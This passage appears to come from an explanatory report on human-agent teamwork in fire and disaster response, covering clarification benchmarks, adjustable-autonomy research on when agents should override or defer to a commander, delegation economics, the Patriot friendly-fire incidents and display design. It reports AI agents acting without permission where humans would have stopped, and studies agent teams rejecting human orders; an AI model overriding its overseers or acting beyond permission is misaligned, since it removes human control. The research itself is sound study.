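The GPT models asked about few of the gaps. Gemini found more but asked many irrelevant questions, which would have wasted a real person's time. No model passed more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask about the gaps.

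An agent that resolves 61% of the gaps can still fail most tasks, because a task with four gaps requires all four. If the agent has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, it has about a 14% chance of resolving all four in one attempt and about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The 36% is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

Agents discover many gaps only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the data, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. A commander who invites questions at a briefing will therefore still need to accept some interruptions later.

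Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing, so the results exaggerate how much not asking hurts ordinary work. Newer models may also do better. They trained a smaller model with rewards for resolving gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

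An agent may need permission even when it has all the facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios involving files, purchases, messages and similar work. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a file to the trash is easy to undo, but deleting it permanently is not.

All ten models stopped to ask less often when carrying out tasks with software tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A designer who only asks a model what it would do may therefore expect far more interruptions than the commander will get.

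When judging proposed actions, the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where at least two of the three human annotators would have stopped. They held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where at least two would have acted. But the annotators often disagreed, so many of these cases have no clear right answer. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes had no effect on some models and lowered the rate by as much as 65 points for others.

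Both benchmarks test whether an agent asks when it needs something, but not whether it volunteers a fact that only the commander can use. The crews at the Seattle warehouse fire failed to volunteer such a fact. An agent can make the same omission even if it completes its own task perfectly.

A commander can reduce some of the guesswork by telling agents in advance when to interrupt. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to act and when to ask, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time. A fire engine's agent, for example, could be told to report any fall in pressure of more than a third and to ask before leaving the alley. The commander would still have to anticipate these situations to write rules for them.

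## Whose decision should stand when the two views conflict?

Suppose the commander orders Engine 4 to leave the alley and fight a fire on Dock Street. The agent has a rule to ask before leaving, so it asks and reports that the fire will cross the alley within minutes. The commander repeats the order. Engine 4 cannot tell whether the commander missed the report and still thinks the alley is safe, or whether the hospital has finished evacuating and the alley no longer matters.

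Such a conflict is an *inconsistency*, a case in which one side expects the other's decision to give a clearly worse result than its own. Schurr and colleagues concluded that a team of agents can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject what a human tells it. When volunteers directed simulated fire engines in the DEFACTO experiments, their orders sometimes left the team worse off than if the agents had worked alone, because the agents had local information that the volunteers lacked. But always rejecting orders fails when an order rests on a fact that only the commander knows.

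Suppose a commander and an agent disagree about how to fight a fire, and the better of their two plans would save eight buildings while the other would save two. If the agent's objections are right half the time, always obeying and always overriding the order each save five buildings on average. A third option, settling the disagreement first, always leads to the better plan, but the fire spreads in the meantime. If the delay loses one building, the team saves seven. If it loses more than three, the team would save more on average by acting immediately on either plan.

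Talking is also worse than deferring to one side when that side is nearly always right. If only 10% of the agent's objections are correct, obeying the commander saves an average of 7.4 buildings, while talking saves seven.

### Agreement against the clock

RIAACT, short for "Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time", is a method for deciding when a disagreement is worth settling. It treats each team decision as a small game against a deadline:

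1. Either the human or the agents hold the decision. Whoever holds it can *decide*, or *transfer* the decision to the other side.
2. Once one side has decided, the decision is either consistent or inconsistent with the other side's view. A human decision is inconsistent if the agents expect it to reduce the team's average result substantially.
3. The team *executes* a consistent decision. If the decision is inconsistent, the team can execute it anyway or try to *resolve* the disagreement, which leads to a consistent decision with a higher payoff.
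4. The team receives the payoff only if it finishes before the deadline.

A human decision also counts as consistent when the agents do not know enough to object, so "consistent" means only that nobody has raised a problem. If neither Engine 4 nor the commander knows that the hydrant on Dock Street is dry, the order to go there counts as consistent even though it is a bad order.

Nobody knows in advance how long each step will take, so the model draws the times from probability distributions. An agent's action takes half a second on average, and a human decision takes three seconds. The software then calculates the expected payoff of each action for every amount of time left, and the policy is to take the action with the highest expected payoff at that moment.

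In one example, a human who holds the decision should make it if more than 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline. Otherwise, the human should pass it to the agents, who decide faster but worse on average. Agents who hold the decision should pass it to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain. Earlier methods divided time into fixed steps. Long steps can cause a planner to miss a brief opportunity like this, while short steps create too many situations to handle.

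All six fire engines might object to the same order at once. To prevent this, an agent that detects an inconsistency commits the whole team to resolving it, and the others do not start separate discussions with the human.

### Why it helps to be able to stop talking

In the 2008 version of RIAACT, a team that began to resolve a disagreement had to finish. The same three researchers removed this restriction in *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009) by adding an *interrupt* action, which lets the team stop a discussion at any moment and act on the disputed decision.

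Suppose a disputed plan saves five buildings, an agreed plan saves six, and any plan saves none if it comes too late. If the team cannot break off a discussion once it starts, talking risks five buildings to gain one. The team should start talking only if its chance of finishing in time is more than five in six (83%). If discussions last nine seconds on average with a standard deviation of five, the team needs about 14 seconds available.

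A team that can break off a discussion risks much less by starting one, because it can still carry out the disputed plan in the last few seconds. It can therefore start a discussion that it probably won't finish.

In the published figures, which use the same distribution of discussion times for both cases, trying to resolve a disputed agent decision is worthwhile with as little as 5.2 seconds left if the team can interrupt the discussion, but requires at least 14.8 seconds if it cannot. A discussion has only about a 22% chance of ending within 5.2 seconds.

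This works only if the team has a decision to fall back on. Engine 4's crew can argue until the last moment if the engine is already hitched up and facing Dock Street, but they have to stop sooner if they still need to pack up their hoses.

### Six agents and a simulated human

Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in the DEFACTO simulator. Each test began with 8.7 seconds left before the fires got out of control, after the human had made a decision that the six agents found inconsistent. The researchers compared RIAACT with always accepting and always rejecting the human's decision, and ran each condition 50 times.

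When half of the agents' objections were useful, RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule at all five settings for discussion length. Its advantage shrank as discussions got longer. A discussion that averages three seconds, with a standard deviation of one, will almost certainly finish within 8.7 seconds, while one that averages 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of two, has about a 5% chance of doing so. The advantage was smallest at the 12-second setting but was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

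In the 2009 experiments, RIAACT could do worse than always accepting the human's decision when only 30% of the objections were useful. The made-up example has the same pattern. If 30% of objections are right, obeying saves 6.2 buildings on average, while talking saves 7 if the delay loses one building and 6 if it loses two.

RIAACT's options include accepting the decision at once, so with accurate estimates it should do no worse on average than a rule that always accepts. The result suggests that RIAACT depends on a good estimate of how often the agents are right to object. A fire department would have to get that estimate from experience, perhaps separately for each kind of objection.

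The researchers used a simulated human in these tests so that they could repeat the runs often enough to get reliable averages. The tests therefore show that the policy uses time well when discussions last as long as the model assumes, but not that a person and a fire engine could settle a disagreement in nine seconds, about the time an adult takes to read 36 words. RIAACT does not specify how they should settle it, because Schurr and colleagues designed the framework to work with any method of resolving a disagreement. The model therefore represents the hardest part of the conversation only by its duration and result.

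### Delegate or ask for a report?

A commander could avoid the argument by letting the agent decide, or by asking for a report and then deciding alone. Economists have compared these two arrangements for a boss, the *principal*, and a better-informed subordinate. The main result, from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), is that the principal does better to delegate than to ask for a report, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the situation.

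An example with standard assumptions shows why. A fire needs between 0 and 100 litres of foam, with every amount equally likely, and only the crew knows how much. The commander's loss is the square of the error, so using 10 litres too many or too few gives a loss of 100. The crew always wants 10 litres more than the commander would, because the commander also cares about other fires.

If the commander delegates, the crew uses 10 litres too many and the loss is 100. If the commander decides without a report, the best choice is 50 litres, and the average loss is 833.

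Asking the crew for a report works less well than delegating the decision to it. If the commander believed exact figures, the crew would add 10 litres to every request, so the commander cannot rely on them. The best they can do is a rough report, in which the crew calls the fire "small" if it needs less than 30 litres and "large" otherwise. The commander sends 15 litres to a small fire and 65 to a large one. A crew whose fire needs exactly 30 litres wants 40, which is equally far from both amounts, so no crew gains by lying. The average loss is about 308, three times the loss from delegating.

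If the crew instead wanted 35 extra litres, delegating would give a loss of 1,225, and the commander should choose 50 litres and ignore the crew. Delegating is better only when the crew wants less than about 29 extra litres. If the fire might need anything up to 200 litres, that threshold rises to about 58, because a more uncertain commander has more to gain from the crew's knowledge.

Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But delegation loses its advantage in some set-ups. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering of the junior's reports makes honesty more attractive, so for some differences in aims the minister does better to listen than to delegate.

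All of these results assume that the two parties have different aims, but a commander and a loyal agent want the same thing. If the crew wanted no extra foam, the commander could believe its exact figure, and delegating and asking for a report would both give a loss of zero. The choice would then depend on how difficult it is to communicate, which this example leaves out. The commander may also know something the crew does not, whereas the subordinate in Dessein's model is the better informed of the two. Dessein's finding about vetoes does not apply either, because a commander would use a veto to correct an honest mistake rather than to restrain a crew that wants too much foam.

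### Players who could say no

*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, describes a field experiment at a British university in which players could refuse a machine's orders. In the game, called AtomicOrchid, they ran around a real area 400 metres across to rescue 16 virtual targets from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each target needed two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Players could measure the radiation only where they stood, while a human commander at headquarters could see the whole cloud.

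The usual positions were partly reversed, because the players in the field had the local view and a software planner with a global view assigned them tasks. Each assignment named a target and a teammate, and the player could accept or reject it with a tap. If a player rejected a task, the planner made a new plan that did not assign it to them. The commander could inspect the assignments, message the players and tell them to do something else.

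There were three half-hour sessions, each with eight different players, most of them students. The first had a commander but no planner.

| Result | Commander only | Planner, first session | Planner, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end (out of 100) | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest health of any player | 0 | 64 | 41 |

Without the planner, the commander sent 43 messages assigning tasks, and only two led to a rescue. The players often misunderstood the messages or never discussed them. They organised the other six rescues themselves. With the planner, players accepted 24 of 52 assignments, rejected 11 and gave no clear answer to 17. They completed 15 of the 24 they accepted and six of the 17 they did not clearly answer.

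All 11 assignments that players rejected would have split up an existing team or paired a player with someone far away. Suggested teammates were on average 86 metres apart in rejected assignments and 12 metres apart in accepted ones. In nine cases, one rejection was enough to get a plan that kept the player's team together. In the other two, the player had to reject a second plan.

These rejections may not have corrected mistakes by the planner. It already had GPS data on how far apart the players were, so rejecting a plan because of distance added no new information. The players may have known how tired they were, or they may simply have wanted to stay with their partners. A tap on "reject" did not show which, and the researchers could not tell whether the players would have done better to follow the original plans.

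Letting the people on the ground choose may be risky. In a separate computer simulation, responders who each went to the nearest suitable task completed 41% of the tasks, and all died from radiation. Those who followed the planner completed 71%, and all survived. The simulated responders never refused a task, so this shows the value of the planner's foresight but not what happens when people resist its instructions.

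Too many refusals could leave the planner with no workable plan. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore suggest that a human mediator could ask players to justify their refusals or to refuse less often. In the sessions with the planner, the commander already did some mediating. Of the commander's 68 instructions, 16 concerned assignments. Six of these repeated the planner's assignment, five added to it and five overrode it. Most of the other 52 guided players around the cloud.

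The planner once calculated that the cloud would cover a target before the players could reach it. The commander advised them to try anyway. The planner had underestimated how fast they could run, and they rescued the target.

The three sessions cannot show how much the planner itself contributed, because only one ran without it and a different member of the research team played the commander each time. The rejections are more informative as an example of how refusal can work. A player rejected a task with one tap and soon received another.

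### The Patriot crews

Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system also had the right to say no, but far less opportunity to use it. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

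The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first incident. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and fired when they received no reply.

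The aircraft's crew did not know that its transponder had a fault. Patriot's computer used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the Patriot crew's check largely repeated evidence that the computer had already counted. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used.

An independent source of information existed, but the crew could not reach it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew's only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

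According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led a study of the human side of the incidents at an army general's request, gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Either way, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was changing and the computer would then have reclassified it. But if it had been a real missile, the crew could not have waited for that.

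The army also had not prepared its crews to disagree with the computer. The British inquiry found that they learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Earlier tests had revealed errors in the classification software, but Hawley found that the operators' training did not cover them. The US military's inquiry, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures.

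### An order that meant more than its sender intended

After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to recheck targets before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that units kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could then classify a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Patriot next reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

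The safeguard had turned a routine preparation into the decision to fire. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. An army board recommended reprimanding him because he could still have called off the shot after launch. Hawley attributes this judgment to hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted.

### What a veto needs

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out how rarely Patriot's targets appeared. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A computer that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile can therefore be wrong in a large share of its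 alarms.

Suppose 30 of every 100 alarms are false, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through. A crew that always fires destroys 30 friendly aircraft. If a crew with no independent information tries to be careful by stopping one shot in five, it can only choose which ones at random. It then shoots down 24 friendly aircraft and lets 14 missiles through, for 38 losses, eight more than if it had never used its veto.

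If a link to the wider air picture lets the crew stop 80% of the false alarms and only 10% of the real ones, the crew shoots down six aircraft and lets seven missiles through, for 13 losses. The veto is now valuable because the crew can tell some of the bad shots from the good ones, rather than accepting or rejecting them blindly.

The air picture is no use to a crew that must decide before it can consult it. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own controllers to approve every shot. The controllers had a broader view, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask them. In Hawley's account, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

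The players in AtomicOrchid could use their right of refusal much more easily. They could feel their own tiredness and see their partners without relying on the planner. A mistaken refusal might lose a target, but the player would get another assignment. Doing nothing was also safe, unlike for a Patriot crew in automatic mode, because an assignment the player ignored was not carried out automatically.

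The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for 35 years, doubts that this can be enough. He argues that people are very poor at staying alert while a machine does the work and then intervening at the right moment, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

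The army added a command centre to help crews understand the wider situation, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested the command centre together with new software, incidents like those in Iraq still happened too often, according to Hawley. He had warned beforehand that the crews in the test were not learning what they needed, so the result does not show how crews with better training would have performed.

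Designers of disaster-response systems now promise similar human control. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a team of agents for earthquakes and industrial accidents. People would keep the high-stakes decisions, and fixed rules would send them certain cases for review. One agent ranks incidents by severity, and another uses the ranking to allocate vehicles. A commander who doubted the allocation might check it against the ranking and find that the two agreed. But the ranking helped produce the allocation, so this check would be much like the Patriot crew's signal to the Tornado. Calling someone at the scene would be a better check, if there were time.

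## Should the commander's display show every agent or a summary?

A commander who doubts a recommendation will usually check the display before calling anyone at the scene. This can resolve the doubt only if the display shows the relevant fact, and its designers had to decide what to show long before the fire started.

Suppose the designers chose to show the average water pressure of the six fire engines. Five engines are at 7 bar and Engine 4 is at 1 bar, so the screen shows 6 bar. It would also show 6 bar if every engine were at 6 bar and nothing was wrong. Showing the lowest pressure would expose the problem, but the designers would have to guess in advance that low pressure matters more than a blocked street or an injured crew member.

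Showing everything means no one has to guess which facts the commander will need, but the display takes longer to read. Say the commander has 30 seconds and needs five seconds to read one engine's full details. The commander can then read six engines, so with 60 engines there is a 10% chance of reaching the one with the problem. Suppose a summary can be read in time and includes the crucial fact 40% of the time. It is worse than full detail for a team of fewer than 15 engines and better for a larger one.

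### Four kinds of display

Armed forces use a *common operational picture*, a single display that several headquarters share. It shows, for example, the positions of friendly and enemy troops and the state of roads and bridges. Headquarters staff used to mark these on maps with standard symbols, but software now does much of the marking. Since everyone has the same picture, nobody has to describe it over the radio, but everyone also has the same gaps and errors. If the picture shows a bridge as open after it has collapsed, two headquarters can check their screens and agree to use it.

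Another answer is a map with *detail on demand*. Each agent or group has a simple symbol, and clicking on it opens a window with the full readings. But the commander needs a reason to click on a particular symbol. Suppose a glance at the map of 60 engines takes 10 seconds, leaving time to open four windows. One click is enough to check Engine 4 if its symbol is flashing, but if nothing marks it out, four random clicks have only a 7% chance of including it.

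A third kind of display lets the commander switch between the map and a view from the ground, as if standing beside an agent. The ground view can show things that a flat map leaves out, such as a wall that blocks a hose.

The fourth replaces a whole group with one symbol. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, tested an oval drawn around a swarm of robots, together with the swarm's average position. Drawing an oval takes five numbers (two for its centre, two for its length and width, and one for its angle) however many robots it contains, while showing the position and heading of 200 robots takes 600. But if the swarm splits to pass on both sides of a building, the oval covers the building too, and its centre may lie on the roof, where there are no robots.

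### The Omni-Viewer

The *Omni-Viewer* in DEFACTO, the fire-response prototype, let the user switch between two modes. Allocation Mode showed a flat map and a list of the tasks that agents had passed to the human. Navigation Mode showed a three-dimensional model of the area, where the user could drop to street level, walk around and look at a fire from a fire engine's position.

Schurr and colleagues built the model of their university campus and its surroundings in two days from laser scans. To save bandwidth, the computer stored the model before the disaster and received only important changes during it. The street-level view was therefore a reconstruction rather than a live picture. It could show a building between an engine and a fire, but it could show a dry hydrant only if somebody had reported it.

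Schurr and colleagues tested the two modes on 20 people who knew the campus. In the first test, people had to find a particular building in screenshots. They took an average of 29.3 seconds with the map and 17.1 seconds with the three-dimensional view. People who have walked past a building can recognise its shape, so the test probably favoured the three-dimensional view. An incident commander from another district would benefit less from that view. The researchers also cite work in which people learned the layout of a place less well by moving through a virtual version of it than by studying a map.

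In the second test, two buildings had caught fire. Twenty people assigned fire engines using the map, then saw the same scene in three dimensions and could change their assignments. Eighteen of them did. The extra view influenced their decisions, but the test did not measure whether the new assignments would have saved more. It also had no comparison group to show how many people would have changed their assignments after only a second look at the map.

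Both tests used still pictures, so people did not have to spend time moving around the model while fires spread. Schurr and colleagues left Navigation Mode out of the experiments that counted the buildings saved, so that differences in navigation skill would not affect the results. Those experiments therefore cannot show whether looking from the ground helps a team put out fires.

### Eight hundred drones on one screen

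A commander could visit six engines one at a time at street level, but not hundreds of drones. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of showing a very large team. The researchers included Julie Adams, who later studied the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell.

One person supervised four *collectives*, each of 200 simulated drones that chose a new base roughly as honeybees choose a nest. Drones flew out from a hub, found possible targets, judged their value and returned to recruit others. Once 30% of a collective supported a target, the collective committed to it, and at 50% the hub moved there. Each collective had to find and move to the best target within 500 metres, then do the same from its new position.

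The operator could ask a collective to investigate a target, which made ten more drones support that target, or to abandon one. Once support for a target reached 30%, the operator could also order the collective to move there without waiting for 50%. Two collectives were not supposed to move to the same target, so the operator had to watch all four.

The *individual display* showed every drone as a moving dot, coloured by whether it was still searching, supporting a target, or committed to a move. The *group display* replaced the dots with one rectangle per collective. Each rectangle had four sections, and a brighter section meant that more drones were in that state. Each target was a square whose upper half showed its value and lower half its level of support. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact numbers.

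Twenty-eight people used each display. Those using the group display chose the best target 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the individual display, and took 3.97 minutes per decision instead of 4.32. The researchers also interrupted participants with questions, such as which collectives were investigating a certain target or whether support for it would fall. Participants answered 90% correctly with the group display and 65% with the individual display.

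When the same software ran without an operator, the drones chose the best target about 74% of the time. So operators who could see every drone sped up the decisions but hardly improved the choices, whereas operators with the group display clearly improved them.

The gain in value was smaller than the gain in correct choices suggests. Targets were worth between 67 and 100 points. The average choice was worth 92 points with the group display and 90 with the individual one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the wrong choices must have been nearly as good as the right one.

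The symbols may not have caused the whole difference. People used the individual display at Oregon State University and the group display at Vanderbilt University, so the researchers did not assign them to displays at random. The two displays also ran on different software and screens. People with the group display kept more pop-up windows open, which gave them an advantage because 16 of the 24 test questions were about numbers shown in those windows. The group display, which did better, was therefore a summary with details available on demand, and people used those details heavily.

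Participants also rated the group display as more mentally demanding. Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing each collective's main activity and target in its symbol, for example "F8" for a collective that favours Target 8, so that people would need fewer windows. Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024), in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, tested new designs on the same kind of task and found that adding progress bars with predictions improved the team's performance.

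Exact detail can cause mistakes as well. When an operator told a collective to abandon a target, a few lost drones sometimes never received the message and kept exploring the target, so the pop-up window still showed some support for it. Some operators repeated the order, possibly because they thought it had failed. Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. That would stop the repeated commands, but it would also hide the lost drones from the operator.

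### The best display depends on who decides

In a second analysis, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), the same researchers added results for a simpler kind of collective. Its drones could find and judge targets but could not build support for a target on their own, so the operator had to do it.

| Who builds support for a target | Display | Best target chosen | Time per decision |
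|---|---|---|---|
| The drones, with the operator's help | Individual | 75% | 4.3 minutes |
| The drones, with the operator's help | Group | 88% | 4.0 minutes |
| The operator | Individual | 75% | 5.7 minutes |
| The operator | Group | 93% | 5.3 minutes |

Roundtree and colleagues concluded that no single combination of display and drone behavior was best. The group display gave the fastest decisions when the drones built support and the most accurate ones when the operator did. Moving from the fastest combination to the most accurate raised the success rate by about four and a half percentage points but made each decision a third slower. A fire commander might prefer the faster decisions. Everyone used the more capable drones first, so practice may also account for some of the accuracy in later trials.

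The individual display had advantages too. People who used it gave fewer orders to abandon a target or move to one, and opened fewer windows. The researchers think these users could see support growing as streams of dots flew towards a target. But the group display did better on accuracy and speed with both kinds of drone. The second analysis therefore limits the first result without reversing it. A designer cannot assume that the best display and the best decision software, chosen separately, will also be the best pair.

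Earlier experiments with swarms had given mixed results. Roundtree and colleagues report that in a study by Walker, Lewis and Sycara, people who watched a swarm predicted its future state most accurately when the display showed the oval or every robot, and less accurately when it showed only a few "leader" robots. Roundtree and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had to send a swarm to one place and keep it away from another, sometimes with obstacles in between. People did worse with abstract displays than with a display of every robot.

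These results make sense if the best display keeps the information needed for the next decision. An operator choosing a target for a collective needs to know which target has the most support and whether that support has reached 30%, or 60 drones. Counting 60 dots among 800 moving ones is hard, and the operator doesn't need to know where each dot is. The group symbol leaves out the positions and shows an approximate count. A person steering a swarm past a wall does need the positions, because a few robots on the wrong side can get stuck while the average looks fine.

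The choice of display also depends on whether the agents can replace one another. A collective of 200 drones can carry on after losing one. But if Engine 4 loses its water, the fire may cross the alley even though the other five engines are working. A single symbol for the whole group of engines would need to show the worst case as well as the average.

Sometimes neither kind of display gives commanders the information they need. The Fort Campbell commander had great trouble telling whether drones flying back to base had finished their task or been hit. Both groups fly back in the same way, so the display would have to show why drones are returning, not just a dot for each one or a total count.

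### When people share the display

Larger operations often have more than one person in charge, so the display has to keep them informed about each other as well as about the robots. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2026) studied this in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* with HORUS, a system whose users wear headsets that overlay computer images on the real room. The wearer sees a miniature model of the robots' surroundings and can mark a robot's destination on it, open a robot's camera view, or drive a robot directly.

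Eighteen pairs of people searched a simulated office and a simulated hospital with three wheeled robots. Each building contained ten markers, and the pair had ten minutes to find as many as possible. In one condition, both people stood in the same room and saw the same miniature in the same place. In the other, they were in separate rooms, each with a private copy that showed the same robots, maps and tasks.

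The pairs found an average of 3.94 markers with the shared miniature and 4.22 with private ones, but this difference is not reliable. With only 18 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one marker. People rated their teamwork much higher with the shared miniature (5.29 against 4.09), and 27 of the 33 who had a preference said it made collaboration easier. They rated the workload almost the same in both conditions.

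However, only the people in the same room could talk to each other, so the better ratings may have come from conversation rather than from the shared miniature. Adekoya and colleagues chose this set-up to reflect how people would really use the two modes, but it cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of talking.

Better teamwork ratings did not always come with better results. The three pairs in which neither person had ever driven a robot remotely found an average of 0.67 markers in the shared condition, compared with four in the private one. Three pairs are too few to show why, but the figures are a reason not to judge a display by how much people like it.

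*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of sharing a room and sharing a screen. Eight pairs worked in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person flew a drone, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find a radiation source, turn a valve to shut it off, and then carry a dummy to safety. Only the drone could detect radiation and only the ground robot could turn the valve, so neither person could finish alone.

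Each pair did the task three ways, in random order. The shared display showed the views from both robots' cameras and from three fixed cameras in the plant. With separate displays, each person saw only the view from their own robot.

| Average result | Same room, shared display | Apart, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 seconds | 352 seconds | 385 seconds |
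| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Delay when handing over to the partner | 6.6 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| Workload rating | 38 | 58 | 42 |

For people in the same room, the shared display nearly halved the number of words they needed. They no longer had to describe what their own robot could see. The display did not make the work feel much easier, since the difference between workload ratings of 38 and 42 could be due to chance. Being apart made the work feel harder, even with the shared display.

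More detail helped here, and two people could evidently handle five camera views of two robots and three locations, although nobody could watch a hundred. Some of the benefit may have come from the three fixed cameras, which people with separate displays did not have. A fairer test of shared displays would have given both groups those cameras.

The two studies also differ on whether being in the same room improves performance. This may be because the HORUS robots could search different rooms independently, while the drone and the ground robot had to work together at every stage. Kenan and colleagues' pairs also had much more reason to know what their partner was doing at each moment.

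Both studies are about people sharing information with other people. People drove Kenan and colleagues' robots by hand, so the robots made no decisions. The HORUS robots could find their own way to a destination, but people chose the destinations and looked for the markers. No robot had to judge which of its observations the humans needed, or work out from the display what the humans intended. Neither experiment included the gap between a commander and an agent like Engine 4, which has reached its own conclusion about the alley.

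The colour coding in HORUS could still help with that gap. The system let only one person control a robot at a time, and coloured the robot white if it was free, green if the viewer had control and red if the other person did. People's ratings of how clearly they could tell who was in control did not differ reliably between the shared and private conditions. Similar colours could show a commander whether a decision currently belongs to a person or an agent, although nobody in the study used them for that.

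### Summaries written by language models

A language model can combine reports from many agents into one paragraph for the commander to read or hear. A forty-word summary takes about ten seconds to read, while separate reports from all six engines would take a minute. The commander can also ask a follow-up question in ordinary language instead of searching for the right symbol.

The drawback of a written summary is that the commander can't easily see what is missing. If Engine 4 stops reporting, a map can show its street in grey, but a paragraph can omit Engine 4 and still read smoothly. The commander then has no reason to ask about it.

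People who tried RELIC's "secretary" found its summaries easy to follow, but a summary can be easy to follow because it leaves out awkward facts. In TeamGym, GPT-5.5 solved far fewer biomedical problems when it had to find the key facts itself. This is stronger evidence about omissions, though indirect, because a model that writes summaries has to do the same kind of searching, and the commander will never see a fact that the model fails to identify as important. Newer models may miss fewer important facts.

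A good summary could also help a lot. Teams in TeamGym did much better on some tax problems after the researchers deleted messages from members who held no key fact, and an ideal summary would leave out the same kind of message. But the researchers already knew which members held the key facts, and a model summarising a fire for a commander would not. The models in these tests also made the decisions themselves, so the results do not show how well a model can brief a person.

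Omissions add up when summaries pass through several levels. Suppose each engine's agent summarises its readings, another agent combines those summaries for a district, and a third writes the commander's briefing. If each step keeps a crucial fact 90% of the time, the fact reaches the commander only about 73% of the time.

Summarising is harder when a fact matters only in combination with another, as the upper crew's finding did at the Seattle warehouse fire. An agent that summarised each crew's report before anyone compared them might have dropped that finding as unimportant, which would have hidden the contradiction. It would be safer for the software to compare the full reports before shortening them.

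Designers can make omissions easier to notice by giving the summary a fixed form, with one line for every engine, including any that have not reported. Each line could link to the original report, as the pop-up windows did for the drone collectives. With 60 engines, however, the commander would again have to read a long list. A shorter version could give the number of engines that have reported and list only the exceptions, but the model would again have to determine what counts as an exception.

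A spoken summary leaves the commander's eyes free for the map. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which a display used colours, written messages, speech and vibration together to tell people about a swarm. People identified the signals correctly 99.9% of the time and responded faster. But recognising a signal is much simpler than following a briefing. People can't skim speech as they can text, and they may miss it while doing something else, as the commander in Memphis missed the trapped firefighter's calls.

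Kenan and colleagues suggest that a future system could detect when an operator is under heavy workload and have a chatbot propose actions. The operator would receive this advice when they had the least time to check what the chatbot had left out. Before relying on such a system, a fire department could test it on records of past fires in which one local report should have changed the plan. The department could count how often the system's summary included that report, and how often commanders who read the summary chose the better plan.

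## Does it help to show the agents' reasons and doubts?

Suppose the agent on Engine 4 asks the commander to send Engine 2, which is busy at another fire. If the display shows only the request, the commander can't tell whether it is a good one. The display could also show why the agent recommends this, what it expects to happen and what it is unsure about. Researchers use the term *transparency* for how far an agent shows its plan, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty to the person supervising it.

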